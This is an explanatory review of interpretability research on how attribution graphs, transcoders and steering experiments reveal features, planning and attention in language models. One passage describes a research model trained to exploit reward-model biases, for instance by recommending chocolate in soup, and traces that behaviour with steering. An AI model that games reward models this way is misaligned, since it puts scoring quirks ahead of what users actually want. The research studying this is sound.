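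The same features can promote a wrong answer along one path and the right answer along another. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", and it correctly answered 27. Features for 4 + 5 promote the wrong answer, "9", but they also contribute to 27 by activating later features that use 9 as an intermediate result.

A path that looks weak in the graph can also have a large effect under steering. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the path from the bias features to this answer was quite weak, and ordinary recipe features contributed more. Steering the bias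 features negatively still changed the answer to "vegetables".

The size of a steering effect depends on how close the model is to giving another answer, how far the intervention pushes the features, and whether other paths compensate. Influence does not account for any of these factors. It is a reasonable way to choose which features to test, but finding the sign and strength of an effect requires an experiment.

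### Features for a word that comes much later

The paths described so far all end at the next token, but in a poem, features can also influence a word the model writes several tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The graph for "rabbit" contains an important group of features on the line break between the two rhyming lines. There, features for the sound of "it" activate features for "rabbit" and "habit", which have positive edges to "say rabbit" features on the last token before the rhyme. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead, and had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

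The "rabbit" features are hard to place in the usual types. They seem to be ordinary features for the word, so their activating texts would suggest an input feature, but they are active on the line break, before the word "rabbit" has appeared. They affect the output, but the next token is "His", not "rabbit". Their effect reaches the end of the line through attention and later features, so neither an output score nor a direct logit effect would measure it.

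The researchers tested the planned words by steering the model at the line break while keeping the text up to "starving" the same. Without steering, the model ended the line with "rabbit" in 81 per cent of cases. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended the line with "habit" in 95 per cent. When they replaced the rhyme features with features for an "ee" sound, the most common ending was "chimpanzee", at 42 per cent. Steering towards another word, "green", worked only at the line break token.

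The planned word also affects the words before it. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features on the line break promote comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit". This is better evidence of planning than a change in the last word alone, because the earlier words also changed to fit the new ending, and "like a starving habit" would hardly make sense.

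The model still has several possible endings at the line break. In 500 samples of the whole second line, 34 per cent ended in "habit", 34 per cent in "it" and 22 per cent in "rabbit". Across a random sample of 25 poems, injecting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with the chosen word in 70 per cent of cases. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The dictionary may lack features for the other words, or the model may not always plan.

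### Tests of planning in open models

Hanna and Ameisen wanted a stricter definition of planning than the presence of information about a later word. They require an internal representation of that word to meet two conditions:

- **Forward planning.** It causes the model to produce the word at a later position, beyond the next token.
- **Backward planning.** It causes the model to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit.

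For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin" and later say it because of this representation, which would be forward planning. It would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" would follow whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen insist on causal evidence, and one of their experiments shows why. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, could predict the animal fairly well in some models before the sentence began. But when the researchers replaced all the activations on the last token of the prompt with those from another story, the model generally switched to the other story's animal in less than 10 per cent of cases. The model's choice therefore seldom depended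 on the information the probes had detected.

For their main tests, they used Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, and a 32-billion-parameter model for behaviour only. Each task requires a small word that must agree with a later one:

| Task | Example | Required word | Planned word | Result for the less common form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | "Someone who handles financial records is" | "an" | "accountant" | The 14-billion model gave "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, and the two smallest models never did |
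| is / are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" | "is" | "1" | Models from 8 billion parameters upwards were always right, and smaller ones mostly failed |
| el / la | "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" | "el" | "pulpo" (octopus) | No model gave "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it |

The smaller models fail because they don't use the number to choose the verb, although they can compute it. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, these models still gave the right number and produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

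The researchers searched automatically for planning features among the features active on the last token of the prompt. A feature qualified if it promoted the planned word or its beginning, or if the word appeared in at least five of the feature's ten top activating texts. Features that a researcher might label as either input or output features can therefore qualify. In the Spanish task, the few planning features they found responded to the English word.

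Hanna and Ameisen then took examples that the models had got wrong and multiplied the planning features by five. This greatly increased the probability of "an" where it was correct, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Amplifying random features didn't help. Multiplying the planning features had almost no effect on examples that needed "a". A model can choose "a" by default, so the planned word matters mainly when it has to override that choice.

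Only a modest share of the influence in these graphs passes through the planning features. Much of the rest probably passes through features that make both "a" and "an" more likely. These features are necessary for producing an article, but they don't help to choose between the two. Here too, a feature can determine the answer without having most of the influence.

Couplets gave much weaker evidence of planning. Qwen-3 14B produced a correct rhyme for about 60 per cent of first lines. In its graphs, the search for a rhyme mostly starts near the end of the second line:

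1. Features for approaching the end of a line become active.
2. They cause attention heads to look back to the end of the first line.
3. The heads copy information about its sound, which activates rhyme features in the second line.
4. These features promote a word that rhymes.

Amplifying the first-step features early in the line made every model except the smallest rhyme more than two tokens sooner. In this path, a feature acts mainly by redirecting attention, so the graph's edges alone would not explain it.

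The rhyme features at the end of the first line meet the condition for forward planning. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced them with features for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and the second line also changed before its last word. To check for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original and altered second lines and had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It was about equally successful with either line, so the altered wording hadn't made the new rhyme fit better.

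Some graphs for the larger models contain features such as "say night" before the model has written "in the". Steering with features like these sometimes produced a suitable phrase, such as "a recurring dream" when the chosen word was "dream". But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only 10 per cent of outputs contained the chosen word, stayed coherent and adapted the preceding words to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes trained to predict the rhyming word of a couplet from activations at different positions. In Gemma 3 models, probes on the line break outperformed probes on the first word of the second line, and the largest gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. Larger models therefore have more information about the rhyme at the line break. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, this result alone is not evidence of planning, for the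 same reason as in the animal stories.

Claude 3.5 Haiku showed backward planning in couplets and the Qwen-3 models hardly did, but this contrast is still hard to interpret. It may come from the models, but the studies also used different dictionaries and tests. Hanna and Ameisen used a separate transcoder for each layer and looked for features that represent sounds, whereas the clearest results for Haiku came from features for whole words.

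### Inhibition and exceptions to the usual order

Some paths suppress a feature that would otherwise be active. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for the assistant's role activate "can't answer the question" features by default. When a question concerns a familiar person, such as Michael Jordan, features for known people or known answers suppress them. The model normally declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person, but it answered that he plays chess when researchers activated the features for known answers.

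A standard attribution graph can miss this kind of path because it contains only active features. The graph for a question about Jordan, for example, would not show the suppressed "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

Inhibition is also common among late features that stay active. Lindsey and colleagues often found features that are active just before a certain word but strongly lower its logit. The Dallas graph has one for "Austin", and the poem graph has one that lowers "rabbit" while raising the word fragments "ra" and "bit". These features may keep the model from becoming too confident, but their exact role is unclear. They count as output features for Lindsey and colleagues, who define the type by the tokens a feature promotes or suppresses. The definition in *Circuit Tracing* mentions only promotion.

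The usual order of feature types along a path partly follows from the model's structure. Edges can lead only to later layers, and to the same or later positions in the text. If input features are mostly in early layers and output features mostly in late ones, most long paths must run from input features to output features. The order therefore adds little to what the features' layers already show. Evidence that the middle features matter comes from interventions such as swapping Texas for California.

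When a path doesn't follow the order, it is usually because the path is shorter. Features on "Digital" lead to letter features without an abstract step, and features for Michael Jordan directly promote "basketball". In arithmetic problems, first-layer features for "=" can directly promote simple numbers as answers. The "rabbit" features break the order differently, because they represent a future word but lead to more abstract features, such as those for comparisons.

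The three-step order seems common, with many shortcuts and parallel routes, but nobody has counted how often it occurs. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes. Prompts with a clear middle step, such as Texas, may be easier to understand and so more likely to be published.

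## How the dictionary and the gaps in the graph affect the categories

How often each type of feature occurs can depend on the choice of dictionary, because two dictionaries for the same model can divide its activity into different features. Every graph also leaves some influence unexplained. Some findings about feature types may therefore reflect the dictionary and the graph's gaps as much as the model.

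### Features of a state and features of a computation

An SAE describes everything in the model's activations at one point, including information that much earlier layers put there, while a transcoder describes only what one MLP computes. In a blind comparison by Dunefsky and colleagues of features from one layer of Pythia-410M, 16 of the 38 interpretable SAE features (42 per cent) seemed to respond to a single token whatever the context, compared with 6 of the 41 interpretable transcoder features (15 per cent). Such features are the simplest kind of input feature. The samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction, because an SAE has to reconstruct token identities that are still in the residual stream, while there is little need for an MLP halfway up the model to compute them again.

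Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, measured how SAE features persist across layers. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small, correlated the activations of every feature with those of every feature in the next layer, and counted a feature as passed through if at least one of its correlations was 0.95 or higher. By this strict standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80 per cent do in the later layers.

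Other features persist across layers. In one chain through the first six layers, each feature has a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the next. A language model labelled the layer-2 feature "instances of the word 'panic'" and the layer-4 feature "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis". The first label suggests an input feature and the second an abstract one. But features with such high correlations must be active on nearly the same tokens, so most of the difference is in the labels.

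Some features in later layers are narrower than related features in earlier ones. A layer-5 feature responds to "special" in several contexts, while a related layer-7 feature responds to "Special" in the job titles of law enforcement officials. The layer-7 feature depends more on context but is less general, so later features don't necessarily represent broader concepts. These results rest mainly on correlations, which only weakly predicted the effects of ablation.

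### Repeated copies and shorter paths

A concept may need a new feature in every layer because the model keeps amplifying it. In many models, the length of the residual stream grows exponentially across layers, and the normalisation step divides by a measure of that length. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 10. After normalisation, its length is 0.1. If the stream grows to 40 and nothing amplifies the concept, the length falls to 0.025. Later layers can prevent this by writing the concept again. A per-layer transcoder represents each of these writes as a separate feature, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent them all as one feature that writes to many layers.

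In the graphs by Ameisen and colleagues for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a CLT shortens the average path from 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph to 2.3, partly by collapsing a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features into layer 1. Shorter paths are easier to read, and a single missing feature is less likely to break them. The CLT graph also has Copenhagen features only near the bottom, whereas the per-layer graph has them at many depths. Part of the concentration of input features in early layers may come from the CLT merging copies of the same feature.

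Besides simple copies, merging removed a loop between different features. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this loop, so if the original model works this way, the graph is wrong about how the model gets from the city to the country.

CLT graphs leave less of the computation to error nodes than graphs built with per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. Replacement is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", completeness is nearly the same (0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders),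 but replacement is much higher with a CLT (0.61 compared with 0.37).

Path length could explain why the replacement scores differ so much when the completeness scores are so similar. If 80 per cent of the influence survives each step, about 60 per cent remains after 2.3 steps (0.80^2.3). With 78 per cent per step and 3.7 steps, about 40 per cent remains. These estimates are close to both replacement scores, but the check is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt. In the 2025 Neuronpedia review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, CLTs also had better replacement scores on GPT-2 and a small Llama model, although per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

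### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

Merging is harmless when several layers only repeat a feature. It is a problem when a layer in between computes something new. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small hand-built network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer compares the inputs in each pair, and a neuron in the second layer combines the two results. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the network perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Four of its first-layer features formed a lookup table, one for each combination of inputs that makes the expression true, and the first layer wrote the final result directly. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can't write to later MLPs, learned both steps.

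Training encourages this shortcut because the sparsity penalty is lower when an early feature writes further ahead than when later features become active. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N. One feature that writes to four layers therefore counts as 2, while a separate feature in each of the four layers would count as 4 in total.

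In language models, this would mainly affect middle steps, where researchers find most abstract features. The same researchers studied how Gemma-2 2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a phrase from the MIT software licence. The per-layer graph contains features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence.

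The CLT graph has no counterpart to these features. Its output features for "sell" connect mostly to features in the first two layers that represent particular tokens or are active almost everywhere. The CLT graph suggests pure memorisation, while the other graph suggests that the model uses general grammar and corrects it slightly to match the memorised text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, and the researchers accept that the CLT may be right in this case. A lack of abstract features in a CLT graph is still poor evidence that the model skipped the abstract step.

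It is unclear how common this is. The researchers' own CLT for GPT-2 small had over three times as many active features in layer 0 as in many later layers, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. But contributors to the Neuronpedia review saw the number of active features rise through most of the model and drop sharply only in the last few layers. The skew towards early layers may therefore depend on how researchers train the CLT.

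Per-layer transcoders can also misrepresent a mechanism. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, describes a toy network that computes absolute values, for which a transcoder can learn a different method from the network's own. The same may happen with arithmetic in real language models. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but attribution graphs contain lookup-table features such as "_6 + _9" instead. The Neuronpedia review says transcoders can "shatter" such geometry. If that happens in arithmetic, some function features are fragments of one continuous operation.

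### Features that are too broad or too narrow

A label for a polysemantic feature usually describes only the meaning that matters on one prompt. The feature that responds to both "synergy" and Michael Jordan can reasonably belong to a Michael Jordan supernode when the prompt is about him, but the same label would be misleading in a graph about a company merger. The feature's type is also uncertain. It resembles two input features because it responds to two specific expressions, but a measure that only counts how many different tokens activate it would make it look more abstract.

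Feature splitting has the opposite effect, dividing one concept among several narrow features. This may be why Ameisen and colleagues found no feature that was active on all twelve of their prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during". The features also seemed to become less general as the CLT grew. A larger dictionary could therefore contain a smaller proportion of broad features, even for the same model.

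In a related problem called feature absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases it should cover, and a more specific feature is active instead. A dictionary might have a feature for US cities that is inactive on New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. A researcher who tested for the general feature with those two names would miss it. Supernodes can group the general and specific features together, but different features in the group may be active on different prompts, which makes graphs hard to compare.

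The design of the dictionary affects the categories, as does its size. *fmxcoders* examines crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers together. Most features in standard crosscoders depended on only one or two layers, and these tended to detect surface patterns such as digits. Features that behaved consistently across layers more often detected concepts such as US states and cities. A change in training that favours one kind of feature would change the measured proportion of abstract features.

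### What error nodes leave out

An error node has no label and no type, and it can hide one end of a path. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written with scrambled letters and capitals. The model refused, and its graph contained refusal features. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal. The dictionary probably reconstructs the model's activations badly on such unusual text. The model may therefore have used word-level features that the graph doesn't show.

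Pruning hides more of the computation. In the graph for the "International Advanced Security Group", completeness is 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. Grouping features into supernodes can leave out even more. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B, Birardi and Paulo report that their automatic supernodes account for 53 per cent of the influence from the prompt to the answer, and the human-made ones for 30 per cent.

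Ameisen and colleagues often deliberately leave "boring" but necessary features out of their diagrams, such as one for "this is a math problem". The mix of feature types in a published diagram therefore doesn't reliably reflect the mix the model used.

### Features that direct attention

Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they omit any effect that a feature has on where attention heads attend. Such an effect may be the main one that "National" has in the acronym prompt. The omitted effect can be the most important step. In one example, a text mentions an Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku follows with "Sally". In the original graph, features on the first "Sally" raise the answer's logit, but the graph does not show why attention heads copied from that word.

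Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. In a standard attention head, the score that determines how strongly one position attends to another is

score = x_q · (W x_k)

where x_q is the residual stream at the attending position (the query), x_k is the residual stream at the position it attends to (the key), and W is a fixed matrix for that head. If SAE features make up both vectors, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features. For a query feature i and a key feature j, the contribution is

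a_i · a_j · (v_i · W v_j)

where a is a feature's activation and v its decoder vector. With activations of 2 and 3 and a value of 0.5 for the last factor, the pair adds 3 to the score. The remaining terms come from biases and reconstruction errors. Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown a QK attribution. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

For "Sally", the important heads attend to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only within these heads' attention calculation, the model predicted other typical aunt names.

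The method also helps explain how the model answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The original graph only linked the letter B in the question to the answer "B". With QK attributions, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend to the correct option because "correct answer" features are active there. They tested this by weakening those features on the correct option and adding them to a wrong one. Error nodes still hid part of how the model worked out which option was correct.

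The "correct answer" features affect attention, but it seems better to treat this as a role than as a further type of feature, and Kamath and colleagues don't propose such a type. These features describe a property of the text, as other abstract features do, and a feature of any type can affect attention as well as later features and logits. In the French version of the antonym prompt, suppressing the "opposite" features in the query made the model produce words for "small" instead of "large". This role shows another limit of the direct logit effect, which could look meaningless for a feature that clearly affects attention.

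Sometimes the decisive difference between two prompts lies in the attention heads rather than the source features. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The features on "banana" that feed into the answer vary somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers. The heads that carry the information clearly differ, with some attending to "banana" when the colour fits and others when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A list of feature types would not show that the heads compare the colour with the banana.

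The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. To explain attention better, Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced transcoders with residual-stream SAEs in every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. This gives up the features that describe MLP computations most directly. The steps through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study.

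### How well the graph predicts changes

The rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and ablation effects suggests that the graphs often identify which features affect which others. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test, in which they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared the resulting changes in each later layer. One layer later, the two resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The squared error was about 0.4 as a fraction of the size of the change in the original model.

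These figures are consistent with each other, because a prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 has a relative error of at least 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, whatever its size. Most of the error one layer later therefore seems to come from direction rather than size. Over more layers, the direction gets gradually worse and the size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model doesn't recalculate the normalisation. The largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful than smaller ones, and per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results for direction.

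These errors weaken claims about a feature's effects, especially on much later layers. They don't alter the evidence about what activates the feature, because the local replacement model reproduces the original activations exactly on the unchanged prompt. For example, a graph is a better guide to whether a "digital" feature activates a "say D" feature a few layers later than to how much the "digital" feature changes the model's final answer.

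### Interpretable features in a random transformer

The features in a dictionary may have clear labels even if they don't reflect anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then was scored on how well it could use the descriptions to recognise the tokens that activate them. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. They fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

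A random network can produce such features by preserving structure already in its input. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of concepts and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse list, so a dictionary can still recover the list. Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that random MLPs may also make the structure sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

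The results were different for abstract features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy of the distribution. A feature active on only one token scores zero. In the trained models, the average entropy rose with depth. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, because most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. This fits *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), which found that features for single tokens are typically present from the first checkpoints, while features for broader concepts emerge gradually.

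High entropy can come from noise or several unrelated meanings as well as from a real concept, so entropy doesn't measure abstraction directly. The control with changing embeddings had high entropy in every layer, even though its features were nearly uninterpretable.

A clear input label is therefore weak evidence of learned computation, since random weights can also produce features that fit such a label. The feature can still be important in a trained model if later layers have learned to use it, but showing this requires an experiment on the model's behaviour. Birardi and Paulo designed their swaps between capitals partly as a reply to Heap and colleagues. Intervening on labelled features often produced the new answer, while intervening on the same number of random features from the same layers hardly ever did. They also let attention patterns change in response to the intervention, so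 the swaps couldn't succeed merely because the graph keeps those patterns fixed.

The swaps test a narrower question than the one Heap and colleagues raised. They show that the labels help to pick out features with a particular effect, but the control features came from the same trained model, not from a random one. Heap and colleagues tested residual-stream SAEs, which pick up whatever the embeddings put into the stream. Training transcoders on the MLPs of a random model would be a closer test for attribution graphs, and would show how many of the graphs' input features appear even when the model has learned nothing.
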